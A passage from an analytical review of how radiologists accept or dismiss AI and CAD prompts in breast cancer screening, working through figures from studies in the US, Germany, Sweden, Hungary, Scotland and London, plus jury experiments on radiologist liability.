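In Plano, the software marked 40 of the 49 cancers, but radiologists had already found 32 of those without it. This overlap is why software that detects 82% of cancers can add only a few. It does not explain why the gain fell short of the estimated 16 points, because that estimate counted only cancers the original radiologists had missed.

CAD would have less to add if radiologists missed fewer cancers without it. In Lehman's study, radiologists without CAD missed about 13% of cancers, rather than 21%. If CAD had marked 77% of the missed cancers and readers had accepted every prompt, sensitivity would have risen by about 10 points. If they had accepted 29% of the prompts, it would have risen by just under 3 points. According to Imaging Technology News, Fenton made a related argument in an editorial on Lehman's results, suggesting that digital images alone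 may help radiologists enough to make any benefit from CAD undetectable.

In CADET II, the software correctly marked 80% of all the cancers and 84% of those that only the reader with CAD recalled. Because these rates are similar, the reader could have found many of the extra cancers without the prompts.

Radiologists may also have searched less carefully when they had CAD. Dismissing prompts cannot by itself make a reader worse than they would be without the software, because a reader who dismisses every prompt keeps their original decisions. Yet among the 107 radiologists in Lehman's study who read both with and without CAD, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. If CAD caused the lower sensitivity, it must have done so in some other way, perhaps by making radiologists less suspicious of unmarked tissue, as in Taplin's experiment.

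If accepted prompts raised sensitivity from 79% to 84%, radiologists would cancel the gain by missing only about one in 17 of the cancers they would otherwise have found. But the evidence that sensitivity fell is fairly weak. The 107 radiologists read 45,990 mammograms without CAD, which would include only about 230 cancers if cancer was as common among them as in the whole study. Lehman's team advised caution about this result because it came from a subgroup.

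Before adopting CAD, Fenton's seven facilities also had less experienced radiologists and recalled fewer women than the 36 that never adopted it. Comparing the seven before and after adoption removes lasting differences like these, but not other changes over the same period. Lehman compared each of the 107 radiologists' readings with and without CAD, which removes differences in skill between radiologists, but they may have used CAD more often on difficult mammograms. Plano and CADET II largely avoid these problems because readers judged the same mammograms with and without CAD.

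The types of cancer found suggest that radiologists did act on some prompts. In Lehman's study, radiologists found more ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), an early cancer still confined to the milk ducts, with CAD than without it (1.2 versus 0.9 cases per 1,000 screens), but about the same number of invasive cancers. Fenton's team suggested in 2007 that this pattern arises because CAD is good at marking calcifications. In CADET II, CAD correctly marked all of the calcifications and 87% of the masses.

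Some of the apparent failure may come from how the American studies defined sensitivity. Suppose radiologists find 80 cancers and another 20 are diagnosed within a year, for a sensitivity of 80%. CAD then helps them find 8 more that would otherwise have been found at a later screen. They now find 88 of 108 cancers, so sensitivity rises by only 1.5 points even though they have found 10% more cancers. The cancers that Warren Burhenne and colleagues counted as missed had also been found at a later screen, so the promised 16 points are not directly comparable with the registry results.

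A gain from CAD should at first increase the number of cancers found, but the effect can fade. Diagnostic Imaging's *CAD's role in breast screening shifts from quantity to quality* (2005) reports that detection surged at some clinics after they bought CAD, then returned to the old rate. In a stable group of women, cancers found early are no longer there to find at the next screen. A lasting benefit should then appear as smaller or less advanced tumours. Fenton's 2011 study found no such improvement in invasive cancers, but a later study of Medicare patients that Masud and colleagues cite found that cancers were at earlier stages when detected with CAD.

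None of these studies recorded enough to separate the explanations. Freer and Ulissey recorded the radiologists' unaided opinions and the prompts but could not count the cancers that went undetected. The registry studies counted many such cancers but did not record which ones the software had marked, so they cannot show how many were missed because a radiologist dismissed a correct prompt.

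## AI prompts shown to individual mammogram readers

The German study PRAIM, by Eisemann and colleagues, recorded which prompts readers saw and whether they accepted them. The registry studies of early CAD did not record this. PRAIM's term for its alerts on highly suspicious examinations is the "safety net".

The alert appears only after a reader has judged the examination normal, so every correct alert marks a cancer that the reader had missed. Readers also get some help during the first reading. The worklist tags examinations that the software classifies as clearly normal, so a missing tag is a mild hint to look harder.

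### What happened to the alerts in PRAIM

Radiologists at the German sites could use either their usual software or a viewer made by Vara, the Berlin company that developed the AI. The AI group consisted of the 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two readers used Vara's viewer.

| Step | Examinations | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Score crossed the alert threshold | 3,959 | 1.5% of all examinations |
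| Reader saw an alert | 2,233 | 56% |
| Reader accepted the alert | 1,077 | 48% |
| Woman recalled | 541 | 50% |
| Cancer found | 204 | 38% |

In the 1,726 examinations that crossed the threshold but triggered no alert, the reader using the viewer had usually already called the mammogram suspicious. Readers rejected 1,156 (52%) of the 2,233 alerts that did appear.

Recalls that followed an accepted alert led to a cancer diagnosis 38% of the time, compared with 14.5% for all recalls in the AI group. Of the 204 cancers, 142 were invasive and 61 were DCIS.

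Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would have missed these 204 cancers without the safety net. This is probably too strong, because for 152,970 of the women, only one of the two readers used Vara's viewer. The other may have noticed some of the cancers without help, and those would then have reached the consensus conference anyway.

The overall results still suggest the alerts helped. After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, and they recalled about the same share of women. The 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000, close to the whole difference. But PRAIM was not a randomised trial, and the true difference could plausibly be from 0.3 to 1.7 per 1,000. The paper also lists Vara among its authors' affiliations.

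Some radiologists avoided the alerts without meaning to. They used Vara's viewer for the examinations tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, which included the most suspicious ones. They switched because Vara's viewer could not enlarge all four images at once for part of the study, and because annotations made in one viewer did not display properly in another at the consensus conference. Switching helps explain the 3,140 unseen alerts in the control group, and it can keep a radiologist from seeing a correct prompt at all.

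Radiologists who saw alerts don't seem to have clicked them away immediately. The median reading time was 99 seconds for examinations that crossed the alert threshold and 30 seconds for those with neither an alert nor a normal tag. But the 99 seconds include the first reading, and suspicious images take longer to read with or without an alert.

Radiologists also found 20 cancers in examinations the software had tagged as normal. That check is now optional, according to *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* (Constantin, 2026), because Vara won EU clearance in September 2026 for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them.

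### How many cancers the rejected alerts could include

The planned follow-up should show whether the rejections were correct. By February 2026, three years had passed for the last of these women, but the team does not appear to have published the results yet.

The published counts still put some limits on the dismissal rate. The table shows the rate under different assumptions about what share of the 1,156 rejected alerts marked a cancer. The table excludes any cancers among the 536 women whom the consensus conference did not recall after a reader had accepted the alert.

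| Share of rejected alerts that were correct | Correct alerts dismissed | Dismissed, as a share of correct alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12 | 5% |
| 2% | 23 | 10% |
| 5% | 58 | 22% |
| 10% | 116 | 36% |
| 19%, the same as for accepted alerts | 219 | 52% |

If readers had rejected alerts at random, they would have dismissed about 52% of the correct ones. To match the 71% from the Chicago study of early CAD, about 500 of the rejected alerts, or 43%, would have to have been for cancers. That is higher than the 38% cancer yield among women whom the conference recalled after an accepted alert, so the alerts readers rejected would have to have been more likely to indicate cancer than the ones they accepted. The German radiologists therefore almost certainly dismissed a smaller share of correct prompts on missed cancers than the Chicago readers did.

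One reason may be that the alerts were much better evidence of cancer than early CAD prompts. At least 204 of the 2,233 alerts (9%) were for women with cancer, whereas only about 1 in 358 early CAD prompts was correct in the earlier worked example. In that example, a recall was worthwhile if the chance of cancer was above 2%. The average PRAIM alert is well above this threshold, so rejecting one is justified only if a second look makes cancer much less likely.

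If readers rejected an alert only when the remaining chance of cancer was below 2%, the forthcoming follow-up should show fewer than about 23 cancers among the 1,156 rejected alerts. A much larger number would suggest that readers rejected alerts too freely. The right threshold in Germany is probably below 2%, because accepting an alert only sends the mammogram to a conference, without committing anyone to a recall.

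### Second readers in Strasbourg

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether radiologists treat a finding differently when it comes from AI. The study used old mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had a total of 95 cancers. Five radiologists and a commercial AI system each marked the images as first reader. Four other radiologists then read all 220 cases as second readers. They could see the first reader's marks and could keep, dismiss or add to them.

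Each second reader saw marks from either the AI or one of the five radiologists, chosen at random. Whether the reader knew the source was also random. All the marks were plain boxes, so their style did not reveal who or what had made them. The team set the AI's threshold to match the radiologists' average sensitivity, but at that setting the AI raised more false alarms, with a specificity of 71.5% compared with 84.5% for the radiologists.

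The team counted results for each breast, so four readers assessing 220 women made 1,760 decisions. The table covers the decisions in which the first reader had marked something.

| First reader's finding | Second reader agreed | Second reader dismissed it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 303 | 13 (4%) |
| False | 201 | 193 (49%) |

Second readers could tell many false findings from correct ones, but the 13 correct findings they dismissed all came from the AI rather than from human first readers.

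Sossavi and colleagues do not say how many of the 316 correct findings came from the AI. The number should be roughly 155, given the AI's sensitivity of about 84% and an even split of the cases, which makes the dismissal rate for correct AI findings about 8%. This is an overall rate, like the 18% from the British study of 1996 films, because nobody recorded which cancers the second readers would have found alone.

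Final sensitivity was 85.2% when the AI read first and 90.7% when a radiologist did. Each half of the experiment had about 184 readings of a breast with cancer, so the dismissal of 13 correct AI findings lowered sensitivity by about 7 percentage points. If second readers had kept every correct AI finding, the AI-first arrangement would have reached about 92%, slightly higher than the radiologist-first arrangement.

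There is only weak evidence that readers dismissed the prompts because they distrusted AI. Readers knew that the mark came from the AI in 7 of the 13 dismissals. In the other 6 they did not know, though they may sometimes have guessed, because the AI boxed things that a radiologist would rarely mark, including patches of normal tissue and large calcifications that are usually harmless.

The AI and the human first readers may have marked different kinds of cancer. Every correct finding by a first reader is one that at least one radiologist could recognise, but the AI can also mark cancers that most radiologists would pass as normal. The AI-marked cancers that second readers dismissed were mostly small masses or subtle asymmetries, with a median size of 11 mm, whereas the average for all the cancers was about 16 mm. If the AI's correct findings were harder to recognise, even readers who trusted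 both sources equally would dismiss more of them. A comparison limited to cancers that both the AI and the radiologists had marked would show whether the source mattered.

The 13 dismissals may also involve fewer than 13 cancers, because four radiologists read each case. In one example from Sossavi and colleagues, a reader rejected correct marks in both of a woman's breasts.

Second readers corrected more of the first reader's errors when they knew who had made the marks (19.1%) than when they did not (13.6%). After adjustment for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI had read first, mainly because second readers were more willing to dismiss its false alarms. Knowing the source does not seem to have made them much more likely to dismiss its correct findings, although the counts of 7 and 6 are too small to rule out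 a difference.

These rates should not be applied directly to a screening programme, because well over a third of the women had cancer, the readers had no earlier mammograms to compare, and they had studied a summary of the AI's common failures before they began. At least one author is affiliated with Hera-MI, which makes the software.

### MASAI and the benefit that remains

A randomised trial can show whether AI helps overall, regardless of how many of its correct marks readers dismiss. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to screening with AI. The software sorted examinations by risk, and one radiologist read the low-risk ones while two read the high-risk ones. It also highlighted suspicious findings.

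*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the main results, and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the counts.

| MASAI | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
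| Interval cancers within two years | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening detected 76 more cancers with no loss of specificity, and an earlier analysis of the trial found that it reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. These results are much better than those of early CAD in the large American studies.

The effect on interval cancers is less certain. There were 12% fewer with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore shows that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse by this measure, but not that it was better.

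Most of the rise in sensitivity came from the extra cancers found at screening. If the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93, sensitivity with AI would still have been 78.4%. Some of the extra cancers would otherwise have been found at the next screening round, and some might never have caused harm, so how much the women gained from earlier detection depends on the proportion of each.

The published results do not include a count of cancers that the AI marked and the radiologists dismissed. At most, readers could have dismissed correct marks on all 82 interval cancers in the AI group. The actual number is probably far lower, because software misses many interval cancers too. If the AI had correctly marked one in six of them, as it did at Johns Hopkins, readers would have dismissed about 14 correct marks. Any dismissed marks on cancers found at the next screening round would add to that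 number.

The trial also can't isolate the effect of the marks, because radiologists were given the risk sorting as well, and that alone could have made them look more carefully at high-risk examinations. MASAI does show that AI can improve detection substantially even when readers are free to reject its marks.

### Interval cancers and who saw the marks

Several recent audits have counted the interval cancers that AI could mark on earlier screening images. In most of them, including the Norwegian study by Koch and colleagues, readers never saw the marks, so the counts measure missed opportunities for detection rather than dismissal of correct prompts.

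Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, studied 46 interval cancers from women screened in Bergen, Norway, in 2018 and 2019. Digital breast tomosynthesis builds a layered image from several angles, which reduces the problem of overlapping tissue. The AI marked the right place in 16 of the 46 cases (35%) and only the wrong place in 11. Three radiologists who knew the diagnoses reviewed the earlier screening images and found that 10 of the 16 correctly marked cancers had either obvious signs or subtle ones that might have justified a recall. Moshina and colleagues treat those 10, or 22% of the interval cancers, as the ones that readers using AI might realistically have caught.

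In a Swiss audit, *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) ran a different AI system on the screening mammograms of 119 women who later had interval cancers. The software gave 30 of them (25%) a score of at least 50 out of 100. The scores were for whole examinations and do not show whether the AI had located the cancers, so even a correct flag might not have helped.

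The published percentages imply that readers in the Swiss programme had already discussed 17 of these 30 high-scoring cases at a consensus conference and sent 10 of them for further tests, which found no cancer. For those 10 women, an AI flag would have prompted tests that the programme did anyway. For the 7 women whom radiologists discussed but did not send for tests, a flag would have made a difference only if it changed their joint decision. The other 13 cases are the only ones in which a flag could have raised a suspicion that had not reached the conference.

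In the Netherlands, Suzanne van Winkel and colleagues ran AI on 42,236 stored examinations. Hall (2025), in *Large Mammography Study Affirms Value of AI in Breast Cancer Detection*, reports sensitivities of 46.9% for one radiologist, 51.7% for two radiologists, and 60.2% for one radiologist combined with AI. These figures are low partly because they count cancers that appeared well after the screening. The radiologists had not seen the AI's output, so the combined figure appears to assume that a flag from either the radiologist or the software would lead to a recall.

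The AI adds 13.3 points to the single radiologist's sensitivity only if the radiologist accepts every correct flag. If the radiologist dismissed 71% of them, as in the Chicago study, the AI would add just under 4 points, and two radiologists would do slightly better than one with AI.

The share of interval cancers that software flags also depends on its score threshold. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, a Norwegian study, reported that the 1% of examinations with the highest AI scores included 8.1% of interval cancers, and the top 10% included 38%.

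The Norwegian figures also allow a rough guess at how many interval cancers were among the alerts that PRAIM's readers rejected. At the interval-cancer rate of the MASAI control group, the 260,739 German women would have about 460 interval cancers. Applying the Norwegian figure of 8.1% gives 37 with an alert, though the number might be somewhat higher because PRAIM's threshold, the top 1.5%, was slightly less strict. Readers would have accepted some of these alerts, so the rejected ones probably include a few dozen interval cancers at most. There is no similar basis for guessing how many next-round cancers they include.

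Only the audit by Ambinder and colleagues at Johns Hopkins covers readers who could see the AI's marks. The table lists it with the others and a British study of Google's system.

| Audit | Readers saw the AI output | Interval cancers that the AI marked or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Moshina and colleagues, Norway | No | 35%, marked in the right place |
| Subelack and colleagues, Switzerland | No | 25%, scored 50 or more |
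| *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, UK | No | 25%, flagged |
| Ambinder and colleagues, United States | Yes | 17%, marked in the right place |

The American share should be lower if readers act on correct marks, because cancers caught this way never become interval cancers. The 17% is consistent with that, but the difference could easily have other causes. The 17% represents only 3 of 18 cancers, and the American team followed women for one year while the Norwegians followed them for two.

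All three dismissed marks at Johns Hopkins were in examinations with an intermediate score. Among women without previous breast surgery or a biopsy clip, 1.1% of examinations with an intermediate score contained a cancer, compared with 13.6% of those with an elevated score. An intermediate score does not meet the illustrative 2% threshold for recall unless the tissue also looks suspicious, so these three dismissals may well have been reasonable.

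Among examinations with an elevated AI score, radiologists recalled 97 of the 98 women who had cancer. In the case they missed, the software had marked a different part of the breast. It is unclear how much the AI contributed, because the same research group had earlier found no significant improvement in cancer detection after the hospital introduced it.

### How jurors judge a dismissed mark

AI output can leave a record that the software was right and the radiologist was wrong, which a patient's lawyer could use in court. To test how much this might matter, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues at Brown University gave 1,334 members of the public a description of a radiologist being sued for missing either bleeding in the brain (652 participants) or lung cancer (682 participants).

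Each participant read one of five versions, which differed only in what they said about AI, and then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the shares who sided with the patient:

| What the participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
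| AI also missed the finding | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI detected the finding | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI detected it, but 50% of its positive results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Participants judged the radiologist more harshly for missing something that AI had found than for missing it without AI, by almost 17 percentage points in the brain-bleed case. Learning that half of the AI's positive results were false removed this difference for the brain bleed but only reduced it for lung cancer. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein thinks people tend to assume that AI is always right until they hear about its errors.

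In breast screening, a radiologist could cite an error rate much higher than 50%. About 86% of the elevated examinations at Johns Hopkins were false alarms, even among women without surgery or clips. The experiment did not test whether jurors would be more forgiving with an error rate that high.

The team then tested whether the order of reading matters. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a 50-year-old with sudden neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding, and the patient received t-PA, a drug that makes bleeding worse. The radiologist read the scan either once, after the AI had flagged it, or twice, before and after seeing the AI's result.

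AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports that 74.7% of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, and 52.9% did when the radiologist had read it twice. The second figure is close to the 56.3% who sided with the patient in the first experiment when the radiologist had no AI.

Reading the images before seeing the AI's result may protect radiologists in court, but Kunar's experiments suggest that it also makes people more likely to miss correctly marked cancers. Radiologists at a clinic that chose this order to reduce legal risk might therefore dismiss more correct marks.

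Neither jury experiment measured what radiologists do. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Baird argues that radiologists agree with the AI because they fear being wrong after disagreeing with it, and that patients undergo needless tests as a result. If so, legal pressure would reduce dismissals of both correct and false marks. This pressure may also vary by country. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, point out that the evidence of jurors blaming doctors who reject AI advice comes from the United States, while in some other legal systems court-appointed experts determine liability.

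## AI flags overruled at consensus and arbitration

Software can also work as a separate reader, as in the German study by Lehnen and colleagues. It assesses each mammogram independently, and if it flags a woman whom the radiologists cleared, one or more senior readers look again and decide whether to recall her. A correct flag is lost at this stage when these readers review the images with the software's marks in front of them and decide against a recall.

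In live screening in Stockholm, Hungary and Aberdeen, reviewers in each place dismissed at least 95% of the flags that only the software had raised. The few women they recalled after these flags often had cancer.

### Who raised the flag in Stockholm

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes ScreenTrustCAD, a trial at one Stockholm hospital from April 2021 to June 2022. The trial used an AI system made by Lunit, which partly funded it. Two radiologists and the AI each assessed every mammogram independently. If any of the three flagged a mammogram as abnormal, two radiologists discussed the case. They could see the AI's score for the whole examination, and an outline and score for each suspicious spot.

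The trial found 269 cancers. At least one of the two radiologists flagged 250 of them, and the other 19 reached the consensus discussion only because the AI flagged them. The AI did not flag 23 of the 269.

Karin Dembrower's team published a second analysis in 2025, covering 54,991 of the women, to see whether flags were treated differently in the consensus discussion depending on their source. The first two columns of figures come from AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, and the last column is their product.

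| Who flagged the mammogram | Women recalled | Cancer among those recalled (PPV) | Cancers found per 100 flagged women |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 1.0 |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 0.5 |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 1.4 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 9.7 |
| AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% | 28.2 |

The panel recalled women flagged only by the AI about a third as often as women flagged only by one radiologist. Yet AI-only flags led to the detection of twice as many cancers per flagged woman.

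The panel also seems to have given more weight to a second radiologist than to the AI. It recalled 14% of women flagged by one radiologist alone, 57% of those flagged by two radiologists, and 39% of those flagged by one radiologist and the AI. Yet the last group had the most cancers found per 100 flagged women, at 9.7, compared with 1.4 for two radiologists and 0.5 for one. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*, the panel recalled 244 of the 632 women flagged by one radiologist and the AI, so it dismissed the flags on the other 388.

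Dembrower's team wrote that the results suggest "a differential reliance on decision support" and that this may reduce the benefit of AI in screening. Grimm (2025) titled an accompanying editorial *Radiologists Were Wrong to Mistrust the Machines*.

### Average and borderline cases

Whether the panel should have recalled more of the women whom the AI had flagged depends on the cancer rate among borderline cases, meaning the least suspicious women it recalled and the most suspicious ones it did not. That rate could be far below the 22% found among all the women the panel recalled.

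In the invented example below, a panel uses the same threshold for every woman, recalling her if her chance of cancer is at least 2%. The numbers are chosen to match the recall rates and PPVs from Stockholm.

| Invented example | AI-only flags | Single-radiologist flags |
|---|---|---|
| Women flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Obvious on a second look (60% chance of cancer) | 15 | 0 |
| Mildly suspicious (3.4% chance) | 31 | 142 |
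| Probably harmless (0.5% chance) | 954 | 858 |
| Women recalled | 46 | 142 |
| PPV of the recalls | 22% | 3.4% |
| Cancers among the women not recalled | About 5 | About 4 |

This panel has no bias against AI flags, yet its AI-only recalls still have a PPV more than six times as high. Recalling the remaining 954 women would find about five more cancers and lead to about 950 unnecessary recalls.

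Something like this could easily happen in practice. When only the AI flags a mammogram, two radiologists have already passed it. If they both overlooked a visible cancer, the panel may recognise it as soon as it sees the AI's outline. Otherwise, the panel sees much the same harmless-looking tissue as they did. When a radiologist raises the flag, a trained person has already found something at least mildly suspicious, so more of the cases will be close calls. Researchers who compare how often police searches of different groups find contraband face the same difficulty, which they call infra-marginality.

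The low PPVs in the Stockholm table are more informative than the high ones because they put a tighter upper limit on the panel's threshold for recall. If a panel recalls the most suspicious women first, the least suspicious woman it recalls cannot have a higher chance of cancer than the average for all the women it recalls. Among women flagged by one radiologist, the Stockholm panel must therefore have recalled some whose chance of cancer was 3.4% or less. For AI-only flags, the same reasoning shows only that the threshold was below 22%. The panel may have used the same threshold for both, or one several times higher for the AI.

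### When reviewers recall more women

If reviewers were dismissing many visible cancers, they should find more when they recall a larger share of the flagged women. A Hungarian screening company's results offer a rough test. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company's clinics introduced Mia, an AI system made by Kheiron, which employed several of the researchers. Two radiologists read each mammogram without the AI. If they decided against a recall but Mia had flagged the woman, a senior radiologist reviewed the images with Mia's marks on them.

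| Hungarian clinics | Flags reviewed | Women recalled | Cancers | PPV | Cancers per 100 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pilot, 2021 | 396 | 6 (1.5%) | 6 | 100% | 1.5 |
| Extended pilot, 2021 | 1,024 | 22 (2.1%) | 13 | 59% | 1.3 |
| Routine use, 2022–23 | 1,186 | 48 (4.0%) | 11 | 23% | 0.9 |

The extended pilot includes the first pilot's clinic and study period. Every woman recalled in the first pilot had cancer, but this does not mean that the other 390 flagged women did. In routine use, reviewers recalled almost twice as large a share of flagged women as in the extended pilot but found no more cancers per flag.

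The clinics had also raised Mia's threshold before routine use began, which should have increased the number of cancers per flag. But three radiologists reviewed every flag in the extended pilot and only one did in routine use, so the single reviewer may have missed some cancers that a group would have caught. With 13 cancers in one phase and 11 in the other, chance could also explain the difference.

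The GEMINI study in Aberdeen used a newer version of Mia in the same way. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, report that among 10,889 women screened in 2023, Mia flagged 1,345 whom routine double reading had not recalled. Two or three senior readers reviewed each flag. They were told to recall women even for subtle changes that might indicate cancer, consistent with the standard British reviewers use to judge whether a programme should have caught an interval cancer earlier.

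Despite this fairly generous standard, they recalled only 55 women (4.1%), of whom 11 had cancer. The PPV was 20%, close to the 21.9% for the centre's routine recalls, and the yield was 0.8 cancers per 100 flags. AI-only flags in Stockholm produced very similar figures, although the software and its threshold were different.

For four of the 11 cancers, one of the two original readers had wanted a recall during routine reading, but a third reader had decided against it at arbitration. Reviewers who saw the AI's marks later reversed that decision. The AI can therefore support a reader's correct suspicion even after arbitration has overruled it, as well as raise a new one.

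A member of the team timed the reviews with a stopwatch:

| Length of review | Flags reviewed | Women recalled | Cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 seconds | 848 | 7 | 3 |
| 30–60 seconds | 357 | 19 | 4 |
| 1–2 minutes | 114 | 19 | 2 |
| 2–5 minutes | 16 | 5 | 2 |
| Not recorded | 10 | 5 | 0 |

Reviewers dealt with 63% of the flags within 30 seconds and dismissed nearly all of those. They had less to check than in a full reading, which takes 30 to 60 seconds at this centre, because Mia marked at most three areas. De Vries and colleagues interpret the speed as a sign that senior readers could assess the AI's flags critically and override them quickly. The times are equally consistent with reviewers dismissing some cancers too fast, and telling which happened requires the women's later medical history.

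Of the 24 women recalled after more than a minute's discussion, 4 had cancer (17%). If these were the hardest cases to decide, reviewers may have been recalling women only when the chance of cancer was well above 2%. But a long discussion does not always mean a close decision, and with only four cancers the true rate could be from about 5% to 37%.

Reviewers also recorded why they did not recall the other 1,290 women:

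- In 53.6% of cases, the area had not changed notably since the previous mammogram.
- In 30.2%, the marked area looked benign.
- In 7.0%, the AI had marked calcium in a blood vessel.
- Scars or other changes from surgery accounted for 2.6%, and earlier tests that had found no cancer at the same spot for 1.6%.
- In only 2.4% did the reviewers see no lesion at all.

The reviewers could usually see what the AI had marked and had a benign explanation for it. In more than half of the cases, the explanation came from earlier mammograms, which the software did not use.

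Many of the flags also came from the less suspicious end of Mia's scale. Both teams calculated that a stricter threshold would have removed many flags but lost few cancers. In Aberdeen it would have removed 449 of the 1,345 flags and lost 1 of the 11 cancers. In the Hungarian clinics' routine phase it would have removed 729 of the 1,186 flags and lost 1 of the 11 cancers. These 1,178 lower-scoring flags led to 34 recalls and 2 cancers, whereas the 1,353 higher-scoring flags led to 69 recalls and 20 cancers. The teams' choice of threshold therefore partly explains why reviewers accepted a low share of flags. Mia flagged 12% of Aberdeen's women after routine reading had passed them, a far larger share than crossed the alert threshold in the PRAIM study by Eisemann and colleagues.

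### What follow-up could settle

None of these three teams has reported how many of the women whose AI flags were overruled later developed cancer. Ng and colleagues had followed the Hungarian women for only two to nine months. In Aberdeen, where women are screened every three years, the last GEMINI participants reached the end of that interval in October 2026. Dembrower's team planned to analyse interval cancers in Stockholm once enough time had passed, but does not appear to have published the results, although the last women had their mammograms more than four years ago.

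In the Stockholm trial, the panel dismissed an estimated 1,800 of about 1,900 AI-only flags. This assumes that the 19 cancers represent 22% of the women recalled after an AI-only flag, which gives about 86 recalls, and that those recalls were 4.6% of all AI-only flags. The estimate is rough because the two reports on the trial cover slightly different groups of women.

A Norwegian study of screening without AI gives an idea of how many cancers to expect after a flag is dismissed. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, followed 487,118 women whose mammograms two radiologists had read independently. Consensus panels dismissed the flags on 30,242 of them. Doctors later diagnosed 117 interval cancers in these women, and the next screening round found another 277. In total, 1.3% of these women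 had cancers diagnosed, compared with about 0.5% of the women whom neither radiologist had flagged.

If the same rate applied to the 1,800 women whose flags the Stockholm panel dismissed, about 23 would later have been diagnosed with cancer, slightly more than the 19 cancers found through AI-only recalls. About 10 diagnoses would be expected among the same number of women whom nobody had flagged.

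A rate above 3.4%, or more than about 60 cancers, would be strong evidence that the panel held AI flags to a stricter standard, because the women it dismissed would have been more likely, on average, to have cancer than the women it recalled because of a single radiologist. This inference would hold only if the cancers were already detectable in the places the AI had marked, so researchers would also have to check the old images. A low rate would mean that few women were harmed by any difference in standards, but it would not prove that the panel treated both kinds of flag alike.

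Follow-up on this scale is feasible. Lund University reports that all participants in the much larger MASAI trial had completed two years of follow-up by December 2025.

### The cancers that arbitrators overruled in London

The AIMS study used old mammograms, so it did not have to wait for later cancers to be diagnosed. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) covered 45,602 women from two London screening centres, most of them screened in 2016, and counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months. The study kept the original first reader's verdict on each mammogram, replaced the second reader with Google's AI system, and compared this pairing with the original two human readers.

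Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated the cases again. At one centre they reviewed only cases where the two readers disagreed, while at the other they also reviewed cases both readers wanted to recall. Each pair looked at the current and earlier mammograms before seeing the first reader's notes and the AI's boxes, which carried no scores. Only one of the 22 had used AI before, though all had watched a ten-minute video and studied 100 example cases. Their decisions did not affect the women's care.

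The table shows what share of the cancers at least one reader had flagged, and what share led to a recall after arbitration.

| Type of cancer | Two human readers, flagged | Two human readers, recalled | One human and AI, flagged | One human and AI, recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found at the original screen (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
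| Next-round (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |

Before arbitration, reading with AI flagged 124 of the cancers that were diagnosed later, compared with 51 for the two human readers. After arbitration, it led to recalls for only 31 of them, compared with 21 for the human readers, so its lead fell from 73 cancers to 10. Overall sensitivity was 49.2% with AI and 48.0% without it. These figures are low because they include every cancer that appeared over the following three years.

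Arbitrators also dismissed 59% of the later cancers that two human readers had flagged, compared with 75% of those flagged by a human reader or the AI. So they would probably have rejected many of these flags whoever had raised them. The comparison may slightly disadvantage the human readers, because the original programme had already failed to diagnose these cancers after a reader flagged them.

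Arbitrators overruled the AI's flag on 93 women with cancer. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers, and the rest were 28 interval cancers and 52 next-round cancers. The next table compares the overruled flags with the AI's other flags. The totals for women with cancer are estimates from the published percentages.

| Women flagged by the AI | Number flagged | Flag overruled |
|---|---|---|
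| Cancer found at the original screen | About 330 | 13 (4%) |
| Interval or next-round cancer | About 105 | 80 (76%) |
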